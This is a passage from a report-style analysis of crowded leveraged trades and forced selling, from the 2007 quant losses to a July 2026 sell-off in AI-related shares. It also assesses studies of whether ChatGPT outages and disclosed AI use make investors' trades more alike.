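The yen episode took place on the same platform that Chaboud and colleagues found to be working well on average. The main difference was the trading strategy. Triangular arbitrage trades finish within seconds and bring prices back into line, whereas a carry trade or factor portfolio builds up over weeks or months, leaving a large position to sell when something goes wrong.

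The more leverage a long-short fund uses, the larger the proportion of its positions it must close to keep the same leverage when prices move against it. Suppose the shares it owns fall by 1 per cent and the shares it has shorted rise by 1 per cent. With leverage of 2 to 1, the fund loses 2 per cent of its capital and must close 2 per cent of its positions. With leverage of 8 to 1, it loses 8 per cent and must close 8 per cent.

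In August 1998, Russia's default caused huge losses at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to trade bonds. Khandani and Lo tested their contrarian strategy on that period and found little sign of trouble among shares. They suggest this was because fewer firms traded both bonds and shares than in 2007, and long-short funds were smaller and borrowed less. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because all three factors changed between 1998 and 2007.

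The growth of hedge funds and the fall in their returns were linked through capacity, the amount of money a strategy can absorb before its own trades use up the profit. The average equity hedge fund in one industry database grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007, while the contrarian strategy's average return fell from 0.57 per cent a day in 1998 to 0.13 per cent in 2007. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that some funds should have switched to other strategies, but funds could also borrow more to maintain their returns. A fund could have matched its 1998 return in 2007 by raising its leverage from 2:1 to about 9:1. Khandani and Lo compare the result to an arms race, because if all managers agreed to borrow less, each would gain by breaking the agreement.

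Profits from triangular arbitrage also shrank as more computers pursued them. But a trader who finds no price gap has nothing to sell, so the strategy could become overcrowded without a crash.

Deep markets did not prevent sudden moves in August 2007, just as ordinary depth had not in 1987. Khandani and Lo estimate that American shares had become steadily easier to trade over the previous five years, and the dollar-yen market was among the busiest in the world. The yen had also jumped by about 7 per cent in a single day in October 1998, before EBS allowed computer trading, which suggests that borrowed money in a crowded trade is the greater danger, whether people or computers place the orders.

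### Later losses in China and the United States

The losses of Chinese quantitative funds in February 2024 fit this account well, with a different trigger. Many funds had bought shares in very small companies through leveraged contracts known as DMA swaps, and Yue (2024), in *Why Can't Quantitative Private Equity Escape the Vicious Circle of Leverage*, describes them rushing to sell those shares at the same time. *How China's equities intervention caused a quant fund quake* reports that state-backed funds worsened the losses by buying the main share indexes to support the market. Large companies rose while small ones fell, so funds that owned small companies and had bet against the indexes lost on both sides. MSCI's *Micro-Cap Crowding and Liquidity Crunch in China Quant Funds* (2024) also attributes the losses to leverage, crowded holdings and the rush into large companies. The recovery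 was less complete than in 2007, and Chinese quantitative hedge funds were still down an average of 8.6 per cent for the first half of 2024, according to The Express Tribune. American quantitative funds lost money more gradually in the summer of 2025, over several weeks in which heavily shorted shares rallied. Crowding could explain this, since a rally hurts every fund that has shorted the same shares, but a slow decline is much weaker evidence of forced selling than the three days of losses and subsequent rebound in 2007.

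## The sell-off in AI shares in July 2026

In July 2026, as in August 2007, hedge funds lost heavily on shares that many of them owned. The quantitative funds that lost money in 2007 had used the same published factors and risk models from the same suppliers, but nobody has identified a shared algorithm that led funds to buy the shares that fell in 2026. Those funds shared the opinion that the companies supplying AI with chips, electricity and data centres would prosper.

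### The essay and the fund

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that the race to build it would need enormous amounts of computing power and electricity. He then started a hedge fund of the same name to invest on that view. Insider Monkey reports that its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, and that it favoured energy and data centres over the usual technology shares. It also bet against some software companies because Aschenbrenner expected AI to damage their business, according to 金融界's *精准接盘AI抛售潮？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

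Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, had $1.5 billion in October 2025, according to Sharon Goldman's profile of him for *Fortune* (2025). Quiver Quantitative's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Situational Awareness Surpasses $20 Billion* (2026) reports a gain of about 270 per cent in the first five months of 2026. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) puts the fund's peak at $45 billion. As much as $20 billion of the growth was new money from investors, according to *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026), a commentary for Interactive Brokers.

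Other investors watched the fund closely, which raises the possibility of herding. Large American investment managers must disclose many of their holdings every quarter, and *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) describes the suspense before the fund's May filing. The filing listed positions worth $13.68 billion at the end of March, of which $8.46 billion were put options on chip companies. Put options gain value when the shares fall, so anyone who copied the filing would mostly have been betting against chip makers. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) reported in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* that by July the fund's investments included the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and SanDisk. The filings also omit short positions and most shares listed abroad. Other funds could have read the essay or the chip makers' results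 and bought for the same reasons, without copying the fund.

### How the fall reached the fund

The banks that lend to hedge funds, known as prime brokers, also hold the funds' shares and settle their trades, so they see the funds' positions almost as they change. On 22 July Vincent Lin of Goldman Sachs said that chip companies had gone from 10 per cent of hedge funds' net investment in shares at the start of the year to 24 per cent in June, the highest on the bank's record. Some of that rise required no buying. If chip shares had doubled while everything else stayed the same, their proportion would have gone from 10 to 18 per cent. But crowding depends on how much the funds own, whether the increase came from buying or from rising prices.

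The selling began in June with the technology companies that run the largest data centres, moved on to chip makers, and had reached component makers by July. Lin said that technology-focused funds had sold more than at any time in ten years of records. The S&P 500 stayed nearly flat. Roytburg reported that chip shares had their worst month since 2002.

Real news contributed to the fall. Mackenzie and Herbst-Bayliss (2026) point to the war in Iran and a jump in the oil price in their Reuters report, *Hedge funds' 2026 gains dented by tech trades in July, JPMorgan says*. Other accounts stress doubts about how much companies were spending on AI. Some of the software shares that Situational Awareness had bet against also rose, so it lost on both its long and short positions, as Chinese quantitative funds had in 2024.

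Reports of the fund's leverage differ slightly. Roytburg, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says it borrowed three to four dollars per dollar of capital, while Hedgeweek's *When leverage becomes systemic* gives leverage of close to 400 per cent. If that means the fund held shares worth four times its own money, a 25 per cent fall in their price would wipe out that money. SK Hynix and SanDisk fell by about 30 per cent, and 金融界 reports that SanDisk was at one point down more than 50 per cent. The fund presumably survived because it sold shares as prices fell and had some of its money in Anthropic, an unlisted company.

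As prices fell, the banks demanded more collateral. The fund sold shares to provide it, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, much as others had sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987. In a letter to investors, Aschenbrenner compared the process to a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". The evidence for the fifth link is unusually direct here because the seller described the forced selling, whereas Khandani and Lo had to infer forced selling from prices.

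### The sale to Citadel

On Wednesday 29 July the fund began talks with Citadel, a hedge fund firm with $71 billion under management. Citadel's founder, Ken Griffin, and his deputies spent the night going through the positions, Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen reported for Reuters. Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares before the market opened on Thursday, at more than 10 per cent below their market price. It bought only the shares financed with borrowed money, Zuckerman and colleagues reported. The prime brokers, reportedly including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, had to agree to the sale because the shares were collateral for their loans. Aschenbrenner used the cash to repay them.

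Reuters puts the fund's loss for July at 67 per cent and its share portfolio at $16 billion. Roytburg reports that about $10 billion of the investors' money was left. These figures imply that the fund started the month with about $30 billion and lost about $20 billion. To lose that much on shares that fell 30 per cent, it would have needed to hold about $67 billion of shares. The $16 billion was therefore probably what remained after weeks of selling, in which case much of the forced selling had reached the market before Citadel arrived. This is a rough estimate from press figures, and it fits poorly with Bloomberg's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026), which mentions the liquidation of only some positions.

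Accounts also differ on whether the fund kept its Anthropic stake. Roytburg reports that it did, and a Newsday columnist explains that it could because banks don't lend against shares that are so hard to sell, so no bank could seize them. But *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026), which draws on a later *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction, reports a sale. Both accounts could be right if the fund sold only part of the stake. If it sold any, the margin calls on its chip shares had forced it to sell something it had not borrowed against.

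### Why one buyer made a difference

Citadel had no margin call to meet, so it did not have to sell quickly. Three weeks later Griffin told clients that it had removed more than 80 per cent of the portfolio's risk, partly through more than $4 billion of block trades, which are large sales arranged privately with a buyer. 金融界 counts more than 100 of these trades and Hedgeweek almost 100. They covered only about a quarter of the $16 billion portfolio, so Citadel presumably hedged much of the rest or sold it in other ways.

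The private sale also kept the discount out of the exchange price. If the fund had sold everything in the open market and driven prices down by 10 per cent, other funds that had borrowed to buy the same shares might have received margin calls too. Instead, the 10 per cent discount cost Situational Awareness roughly $1.6 billion and did not reduce the value of anyone else's collateral. In the earlier feedback formula, the transfer set the next round of price falls close to zero, which broke the loop. Traders who had bet on a fire sale had less reason to stay short, and those who closed their bets had to buy shares.

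The shares rose on Thursday when the news came out. Investors told Herbst-Bayliss and Mackenzie (2026) of Reuters that the purchase had helped to steady the market on the last two trading days of July, and the *Financial Times* headline on PULSE's *Citadel’s swoop on Situational Awareness helped stem a $3tn AI rout* (2026) makes a similar claim. Sosnick thought that Citadel had probably gained a double-digit percentage in less than a day. *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), an award notice from the trade publication Risk.net, confirms that Citadel eventually closed the positions at a profit. Such a quick rebound suggests that forced selling had pushed the shares below what other investors would pay, which supports the fourth link, price pressure. But Microsoft and Amazon had also just published good results, so the purchase does not explain the whole recovery.

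This remedy requires a buyer who has ample capital, can act quickly and does not hold the same positions. "There are only a few firms that could take down this much risk," an investor told Reuters. Rescuing one fund also does not protect the others. Citadel took over part of Sowood's portfolio at the end of July 2007, a week before the quantitative funds' losses.

The banks came out well this time. Semafor compares the episode with the 2021 collapse of Archegos, an investment firm that had also borrowed heavily to buy shares in a few companies. In that case, the slower lenders took the losses. It is less clear why the banks had lent Situational Awareness so much. On 7 July the Bank of England had warned that leverage in equity markets had "increased significantly" (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). In August the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, sent subpoenas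 to several large banks about the fund's trading. The subpoenas do not in themselves imply wrongdoing.

### How other hedge funds fared

Many other funds lost money on the same shares, though far less. The figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different samples. The figure for technology funds is from the data company Hedge Fund Research, as reported in WealthBriefing's *July Proves A Chilly Month For Tech-Related Hedge Funds* (2026). The worst group average is from Goldman, as reported in Hedgeweek's *Asia long-short hedge funds on course for worst monthly losses, says Goldman* (2026).

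| Funds | Return in July 2026 | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Citadel's flagship fund | +6% | Herbst-Bayliss and Mackenzie |
| Multi-strategy funds | −2.2% | Mackenzie and Herbst-Bayliss |
| Quantitative share funds | −5% | Mackenzie and Herbst-Bayliss |
| Technology long-short funds | −7% | WealthBriefing |
| Asia-Pacific stock pickers | −9.4% | Mackenzie and Herbst-Bayliss |
| Asia long-short funds, to 28 July | −18.6% | Hedgeweek |
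| Situational Awareness | −67% | Herbst-Bayliss and colleagues |

One of the two Asian figures is twice the other. JPMorgan's figure covers the whole month, including the recovery at the end, and the two banks serve different clients.

The best evidence on overlapping holdings is a basket that Goldman keeps of the shares hedge funds most often own. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer historic July setback as AI trade unravels* reports that crowding in popular shares reached a record in the second quarter, and that in July the basket had its worst month relative to the S&P 500 in more than 20 years of data. That comparison alone is weak evidence of selling pressure, because the bad news was about chip shares, which the funds owned, and the basket would have done badly even if no fund had traded. But Goldman also recorded hedge funds cutting their positions in Asia for eight trading days in a row,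 and the largest five-day reduction it had ever seen there.

JPMorgan reported that hedge funds' leverage was the same at the end of July as at the beginning. This can be consistent with Goldman's account, because a fund that loses money and sells just enough shares to restore its old ratio of shares to capital ends the month with the same leverage and a smaller portfolio.

### Crowding without a shared algorithm

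None of the bankers, investors or reporters in these accounts attributes the buying or the selling to AI tools. JPMorgan's analysts blamed crowded technology bets and momentum trading. Lin also blamed crowding, along with small investors and the spread of leveraged ETFs. This is weak evidence that AI tools played no part, since a prime broker sees a client's trades but not the reasons for them. Some managers had probably asked a language model about SK Hynix, but nobody has shown that the answers were alike or that they changed what anyone bought.

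Funds that follow simpler formulas certainly sold too. Leveraged ETFs promise a multiple of a share's or an index's daily return, so they must buy after rises and sell after falls. One that promises double the return on $1 billion of its own money holds $2 billion of shares. After a 10 per cent fall it has $1.8 billion of shares and $0.8 billion of its own money, so it must sell $0.2 billion to get back to double. Funds that cut their positions when volatility rises were also selling. In early July Goldman reported that funds run by algorithms had lost about a quarter of their gains for the year, according to Finimize's *AI Trade Unwind Hands Quant Funds Their Worst Run Since August* (2026).

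These rules made the fall worse, but they do not explain why so many stock pickers owned the same companies in June. JPMorgan assumed that quantitative share funds had leverage of 450 per cent, the highest of any group it tracked, yet these funds lost about half as much as the Asia-Pacific stock pickers. If shared models had been the main source of the crowding, the quantitative funds should have lost the most.

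People reading the same news and watching the same shares rise can therefore crowd into a trade and be forced out of it together. A similar crash in a market full of AI advisers would not by itself show that the advisers had caused it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI advisers raise the yearly probability of such a sell-off from 10 to 15 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance that they make no difference. If a sell-off happens the next year, she should raise her estimate of the chance that they matter only to 60 per cent. Even if they do matter, two in three sell-offs would have happened anyway, so the chance that AI advisers caused this one is a third of 60 per cent, or about 20 per cent.

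For the same reason, the July 2026 sell-off does not prove that AI advisers are harmless. A shared model might still bring more funds into a trade than an essay can, or bring them in faster. To find out, a researcher would have to compare firms that used the same model with similar firms that did not, and check whether the users bought more of the same shares before the fall and sold more of them during it.

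## ChatGPT outages and the orders of small investors

Unexpected ChatGPT outages come close to an ideal experiment for testing whether a shared model changes what people trade, which would be to switch the model off for an hour while the news and the market carried on as usual. Everyone who relies on ChatGPT loses it at the same moment, and researchers can compare trading during the outage with trading at the same time of day on earlier days.

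The main study of this kind covers only small investors, meaning people who trade their own savings through a broker, so it is not evidence about banks or funds. It is still relevant to the five links for two reasons. Small investors have no mandate or risk manager restricting their orders, so if shared advice leads to similar trades anywhere, it should do so among them. Institutions also have to trade at the prices these orders help set.

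Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, surveyed 2,175 small investors and found that nearly half used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information. Alsahli (2026), in *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, expects these investors to become a new kind of noise trader, the economists' term for someone who mistakes worthless signals for information. Because they share a tool, Alsahli expects them to be wrong at the same time.

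### How an outage becomes a test

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, identified 21 full outages that overlapped American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. The shortest overlapped 16 minutes of trading and the longest an entire session of six and a half hours. On 20 March 2023, for example, ChatGPT went down at 12.41 pm and stayed down until after the market closed at 4 pm. For each share, He compared the 40 five-minute intervals of that afternoon with the same intervals on 13, 14, 16 and 17 March, leaving out 15 March because ChatGPT had failed that day too. This accounts for some shares always trading more than others, and for trading usually being busiest near the open and the close.

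Market records do not show who placed an order, so He identified small investors' trades by their prices. Brokers often send these orders to off-exchange dealers, who improve on the best public price by a fraction of a cent. A purchase at $49.998 therefore probably came from a small investor. After He removed shares that small investors rarely trade, the sample covered 2,340 companies.

The method works only if outages are unrelated to the market. OpenAI's incident reports explain 11 of the 21 outages, and none of the causes, which include software bugs and a data centre's power failure, has a plausible connection with share prices. As another check, the study behind *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, found that automated arbitrage programs in cryptocurrency markets kept trading at close to their normal rates during outages, as one would expect if those programs do not consult a chatbot.

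### What changed while ChatGPT was down

| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Small investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of small investors' trades | −6.3% |
| Share of price movements explained by the main common component, whole market | from 17.0% to 11.4% |
| The same, within industries | from 20.8% to 14.1% |
| Price impact | −15% |
| Effective spread (the cost of buying and then selling at once) | −4.4% |
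| Volatility of individual shares | −9.0% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility common to an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility common to the whole market | −27.5% |

Shares moved more independently during ChatGPT outages. This follows from a weakening of the main common component, the single pattern of rises and falls that accounts for most of the movement in all the shares together.

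He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer". If thousands of people base their views on one model, their mistakes are correlated and don't cancel out, which raises ρ in the earlier formula for combined orders. Investors can't escape the resulting volatility by owning shares in many companies.

The fall in trading is the strongest evidence linking ChatGPT to what small investors do, but it should be treated with some caution. When the comparison was repeated as if each outage had happened a day earlier, when ChatGPT was working, small investors still made 3.6 per cent fewer trades than usual. That fall is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is more than half the size of the fall during the actual outages.

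If ChatGPT makes small investors trade alike, their orders should become less one-sided during outages. Order imbalance is purchases minus sales as a share of all trades, so 27 purchases and 9 sales give 18/36, or 0.5. The average imbalance, ignoring direction, was 0.29, and outages did not change it significantly. The estimated effect was a slight increase, the opposite of the prediction. Across the whole market, the main common pattern in small investors' orders explained 3.2 per cent of the variation when ChatGPT was working and 3.0 per cent during outages, but the difference was not significant. Within industries, the share fell from 2.5 to 1.5 per cent during outages.

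A share's imbalance clearly varied more from one interval to the next during outages, by about 1 per cent. He interprets this as people disagreeing more without ChatGPT. But a smaller number of trades tends to be more lopsided by chance alone. If every trade were an independent coin toss, 6.3 per cent fewer trades would make the imbalance about 3 per cent more variable, so the drop in trading could explain some or all of the rise.

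The evidence that investors' opinions about a share diverged more during outages has a similar weakness. He had no record of opinions, so he inferred them from unusual trading volume. One of his three measures is the volume that a share's price movements do not explain. Prices moved 9 per cent less during outages but volume fell by only 5.6 per cent, so that measure could rise without anyone changing their mind.

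Fewer trades would also lower volatility. By a common rule of thumb, volatility is proportional to the square root of volume, so a 5.6 per cent fall in volume would lower volatility by about 3 per cent. This leaves most of the 9 per cent fall in shares' volatility unexplained, and nearly all of the 27.5 per cent fall in market-level volatility.

The 27.5 per cent figure, however, rests on less data than the sample size suggests. The market's movement is the same for every share, so the comparison is effectively between 21 outages and about a hundred other windows, some of them very unusual. For the outage from 2 pm to 4 pm on 26 December 2024, one comparison day is 18 December, when the Federal Reserve signalled fewer interest-rate cuts at 2 pm and the S&P 500 closed almost 3 per cent down. The comparison days for 20 March 2023 fell in the week after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. A few such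 pairs could account for much of the difference. He dropped the four outages that coincided with scheduled economic announcements and still found lower volatility in individual shares, but this check does not address the turbulent comparison days. Without the five outages that began around the market's opening, the fall in individual shares' volatility was slightly larger, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish it from zero.

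Trading also became cheaper during outages. He attributes this to small investors' habit of selling shares that rose overnight and buying those that fell, which gives other traders someone to trade with. The habit was more than five times as strong during outages, though still slight. A 1 per cent overnight rise moved the imbalance towards selling by 0.017, compared with 0.003 when ChatGPT was working.

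### Did small investors sell too much?

He checked whether prices recovered after small investors sold. A recovery would suggest, as it did in August 2007, that the selling had pushed prices below fundamental value.

If small investors' sales of a share outnumber their purchases by three to one (an imbalance of −0.5), He's estimates imply that, when ChatGPT is working, the price falls a further 0.005 per cent over the next five minutes but is about 0.1 per cent higher three days later than it would otherwise be. During outages, the price does not fall further in those five minutes, and it is about 0.14 per cent lower three days later. Sellers seem to have overreacted when ChatGPT was working and to have been right during outages.

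He also split the selling into a part that continued earlier selling, a part that responded to recent price changes, and a remainder. The difference between outages and normal times came mostly from the remainder, which makes it less likely that the rebound was just the reward traders earn for dealing with people in a hurry. The effect was weaker for companies with a lot of recent news, where He expects ChatGPT's answers to vary more.

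These results are fragile. The estimated differences between how prices moved after selling during outages and after selling at normal times are significant only at the 10 per cent level, so chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in ten. Five days after the selling, the difference is not significant. The overshoot is also tiny, and the rebound is more than fifteen times as large. Some of the fall may have happened during the selling, which this test doesn't measure, but something else could have caused part of the rebound.

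The results for buying point the other way. He's text reports no significant effect of outages on price changes after purchases, but the most precise estimate in this test is for purchases. With an imbalance of 0.5 towards buying, the price was about 0.08 per cent higher three days later when ChatGPT was working and 0.19 per cent lower when it was not. Taken at face value, these results mean that ChatGPT made small investors worse at selling and better at buying. He gives more weight to the selling results, because people can sell only what they own and so probably think harder about selling.

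The data contain no prompts, answers or accounts, so they cannot show whether the people who sold had consulted ChatGPT or what advice it gave. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study that gives more direct evidence by comparing small investors' trades with an AI-generated measure of sentiment. The trades began to follow this measure almost as soon as ChatGPT was released, and followed it less closely during outages. This supports the third link, from advice to positions, but does not show that the advice was wrong.

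### The opposite reading of the same outages

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) had already used the method to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers examined eight outages between February and August 2023 and counted trades by all investors. Volume fell by about 10 per cent according to Vince Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the three researchers' university, and by about 6 per cent according to a later one, Alvin Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. Lee lists 11 outages in the same months, so deciding what counts as an outage involves judgement.

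Chong reports that trading volume began to fall only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that people used ChatGPT for reading and analysis rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, and among institutions than among small investors. A shared model may therefore affect institutions' trading too, although lower volume does not show that their trades were similar.

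Cheng and colleagues also found that price impact and volatility fell during outages, and the 2024 version of their study (Cheng, Lin and Zhao) found that spreads narrowed. They interpret these changes as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading, while He attributes the same changes to correlated mistakes.

Having fewer informed traders would narrow the spread because market makers would lose less money to them. Suppose a share trades at about $100 and one order in ten comes from somebody who knows it is worth $100.50. A market maker who sells at $100.05 loses 45 cents on that order and earns 5 cents on each of the other nine, so she breaks even. If an outage stops half the informed traders, only one order in 19 comes from an informed trader, and she can break even by selling at about $100.03. The narrower spread makes trading cheaper during the outage, but the price takes longer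 to reach $100.50.

Under both readings, trading should cost less during outages, so the liquidity results cannot show which is right. A better test is whether prices end up closer to fundamental value. Cheng and colleagues report that ChatGPT-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run. Their 2024 version measured ChatGPT use by how far each share's trading volume fell during outages. But shares with many ChatGPT users may differ in other ways, such as having more news to analyse, and that alone could make their prices more informative.

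Cheng told Lee that the improvement depended on relatively few people trading with ChatGPT, and that if nearly everyone used one tool there would be "one voice in the market". That need not be harmful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated markets, agreement among language models speeds up price discovery when their shared information is accurate.

### Orders after ChatGPT's launch

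Outages last for hours, so they show little about how ChatGPT changes trading over months. J. Wang's *Large language models, price discovery, and synchronized trading* (2026) covers the period after ChatGPT's public launch in November 2022. According to the summary in Zhang's *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), orders for the shares of hard-to-read companies became more one-sided, as they would if investors had come to share the errors of common models.

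One-sided orders alone don't show that those investors were wrong, because they may have understood the companies better. Research from the University at Buffalo fits that explanation more closely. According to the UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*, researchers estimated how much useful insight an AI system could draw from each company's filings for a non-expert. For the companies where it could draw the most, small investors' trading became more alike after the launch, but trading costs fell and volatility became steadier.

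Such comparisons are weaker evidence of causation than outages. The launch happened only once, and a boom in AI shares followed it. Companies with complicated filings might have reacted differently to that boom even if nobody had asked a chatbot about them.

### Where the findings conflict and where they fit

The study by He and the one by Wang appear to disagree about whether ChatGPT makes orders more one-sided, but both could be right. The first measured the average stock, while the second's result concerns companies that are hard to understand. Also, an investor who asked ChatGPT for advice on Monday can still act on it during an outage on Tuesday, so studying short outages would miss the effect of a habit that took months to form.

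Cheng and colleagues find that ChatGPT increases informed trading, while the Buffalo researchers find that informed trading declined after the launch. This difference may also be a matter of time. On the morning a company publishes a 100-page report, investors with ChatGPT know more than investors without it. Over many months, as more people become able to read such reports easily, fewer have an advantage.

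The evidence on selling is harder to reconcile. In He's study the damage appears in selling, while the Buffalo researchers find that AI affects responses to good news more than to bad. A more basic problem is that the same outages cannot show both that ChatGPT moves prices away from fundamental value on average and that it moves them closer. Neither study has strong evidence on this point, although He's result for buying gives some support to Cheng and colleagues.

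*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, which is closely related to Wang's paper, offers a theory that allows for both results. As more people use language models, their orders contain more information but also more shared mistakes, so the market improves at first and then gets worse. The paper finds that prices adjusted more slowly during outages and that efficiency gains peaked about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch, around mid-October 2023. All the outages Cheng and colleagues studied came before that peak, but so did 14 of He's 21, so timing can explain only part of the disagreement.

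How people use the tool probably matters as well. Lin Peng, a finance professor at Baruch College, and co-authors compared AI-written content on two websites. It improved price discovery on Seeking Alpha, where editors select the articles, but amplified noise trading on WallStreetBets, an unmoderated forum. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses records of real conversations, which He lacked, and finds that most of the variation in chatbots' answers depended on who was asking. This counts against the idea that everyone receives the same advice. The paper also associates chatbot use with both more informed trading and lower liquidity, as Cheng and colleagues' explanation predicts.

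Newer outages could provide a larger test, since ChatGPT failed again in February and April 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *How Many Times This Year?*. But people can now switch to other chatbots, which He argues makes the measured effects too small. To address this, LeCompte (2026), in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, describes a study that covers outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Switching may hide even more than He suggests. In Zhang's record of daily advice on 24 large American shares, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all recommended buying in 97 per cent of the cases in calm markets where all three gave an opinion. An investor who switches chatbots during an outage may therefore get the same recommendation, in which case the outage would not show up in the data even if language models had made everyone's trades alike.

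## Fund filings and whether users of AI hold the same shares

The outage studies had data on trades but not on who placed them or whether that person had asked a chatbot. Public filings identify American institutions and list their holdings, and some also disclose that the firm uses AI. Researchers can therefore check whether firms that disclose AI use own or sell the same shares. This tests the third link, similar positions.

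### What the filings contain

Investment advisers, the firms that manage money for funds and other clients, describe their methods in a brochure filed as part of Form ADV. Some disclose there that they use AI to choose investments. Mutual funds and ETFs report monthly returns and holdings on Form N-PORT. Managers with at least $100 million of American-listed shares list them every quarter on Form 13F. Hedge funds do not file Form N-PORT, so the most heavily leveraged investors appear only in the quarterly 13F lists, which omit their debts and short positions.

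Fund documents are an unreliable guide to who uses AI. Searching them for terms such as "machine learning" turns up many funds that don't use AI to invest. Leung, Wong and Lu (2025), in *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability*, searched the prospectuses of 87,090 share funds for the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. They found such terms in 16,529, but only 4,827 of those funds used AI to make investment decisions. Others mentioned it as a trend, as part of a manager's experience, or because they invested in AI companies. Fund documents can also leave out AI use. Quantitative funds have long used machine learning without always advertising it as AI, according to the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, quoted in Finadium's *ESMA examines AI reality vs. hype for EU investment funds*.

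### Returns and sales at funds that disclose AI

Meng and Chen (revised December 2026) compared 601 American funds whose advisers disclose using AI in their investing with 1,422 funds whose advisers do not. Returns in the first group moved together less than in the second. If two funds in the second group had a correlation of 0.50, the estimate implies about 0.39 for two funds in the first, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.23 to 0.53. The interval includes 0.50, so the data do not establish that the AI group moves together less, but a much higher correlation in that group would fit the data poorly.

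The 601 funds belong to only 34 advisers, so the results depend heavily on how a few advisers are labelled. When Meng and Chen used an earlier set of labels for ten disputed advisers, the upper end of the interval in the same example rose from 0.53 to 0.60.

The study also measured how far funds' sales overlapped in three periods of stress: the pandemic crash of March 2020, the sell-off of August 2024, when Japan's main share index fell by 12.4 per cent in one day, and the falls of April 2025. The AI group's sales overlapped more in all three, which is consistent with the concern about shared models, but the interval for each difference includes zero. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more on its overlap scale, and the largest estimate was 0.041.

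### How much the labels matter

An AI classifier sorted brochures by whether they disclosed the use of AI in investing. In a check on 50 advisers, it was counted as correct for 45, but 40 of these were counted as correct only because an earlier AI reader had given the same answer. Meng and Chen judged only the ten disputed cases themselves, and the classifier was wrong in five of them.

A second check used Qwen3-235B, a Chinese language model, to read the same passages from 365 advisers. The two classifiers agreed on 67.7 per cent of them, but two classifiers that guessed would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

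κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The first classifier answered "yes" for 168 advisers, or 46 per cent, and Qwen for 144, or 39 per cent. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "yes" for 18 per cent of advisers and "no" for 33 per cent, so they would agree on 51 per cent. They agreed on 67.7 per cent, which gives a kappa of (0.677 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508), or 0.34, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The counts imply that both classifiers said "yes" for 97 advisers and that only one did for 118.

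Some of the disagreement comes from a strict rule that treated Qwen's answer as unclear if its supporting quote failed a check. Without the rule, kappa rises to 0.52. That is still low for a label that every comparison depends on, and changing the classifier changed several of the results.

| Difference between the AI group and the rest | First classifier (95% interval) | Qwen3-235B (95% interval) |
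|---|---|---|
| Returns moving together | −0.140 (−0.317 to 0.037) | −0.275 (−0.465 to −0.086) |
| Overlap in sales, March 2020 | 0.016 (−0.010 to 0.068) | 0.177 (−0.006 to 0.230) |
| Overlap in sales, August 2024 | 0.041 (−0.003 to 0.068) | 0.013 (−0.028 to 0.041) |
| Overlap in sales, April 2025 | 0.033 (−0.016 to 0.063) | −0.006 (−0.027 to 0.040) |
| Growth in similarity of 13F holdings | −0.002 (−0.007 to 0.003) | 0.009 (0.006 to 0.013) |

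With Qwen's labels, the AI group's returns clearly moved together less, yet its share portfolios became similar slightly faster. The greatest overlap in sales came in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's launch. Because the labels come from 2025 and 2026 brochures, a "yes" for 2020 means only that the adviser later said it used AI. If the March 2020 figure is more than noise, it probably reflects some other trait that these advisers share.

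### Why the benchmark matters

Meng and Chen also asked whether large managers' portfolios in general had become more alike, using the 13F filings of 1,556 managers from 2013 to 2025. One measure looks at active positions, meaning how much more or less of each share a manager holds than a benchmark portfolio does. For two managers with active positions a and b in each share, the similarity is

cosine = Σ ab / (√Σa² × √Σb²)

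Similarity is 1 if managers make the same bets, 0 if their bets are unrelated and −1 if their bets are opposite. Average similarity rose by 227.7 per cent when measured against the combined portfolio of all managers, and by 27.6 per cent when measured against the average manager.

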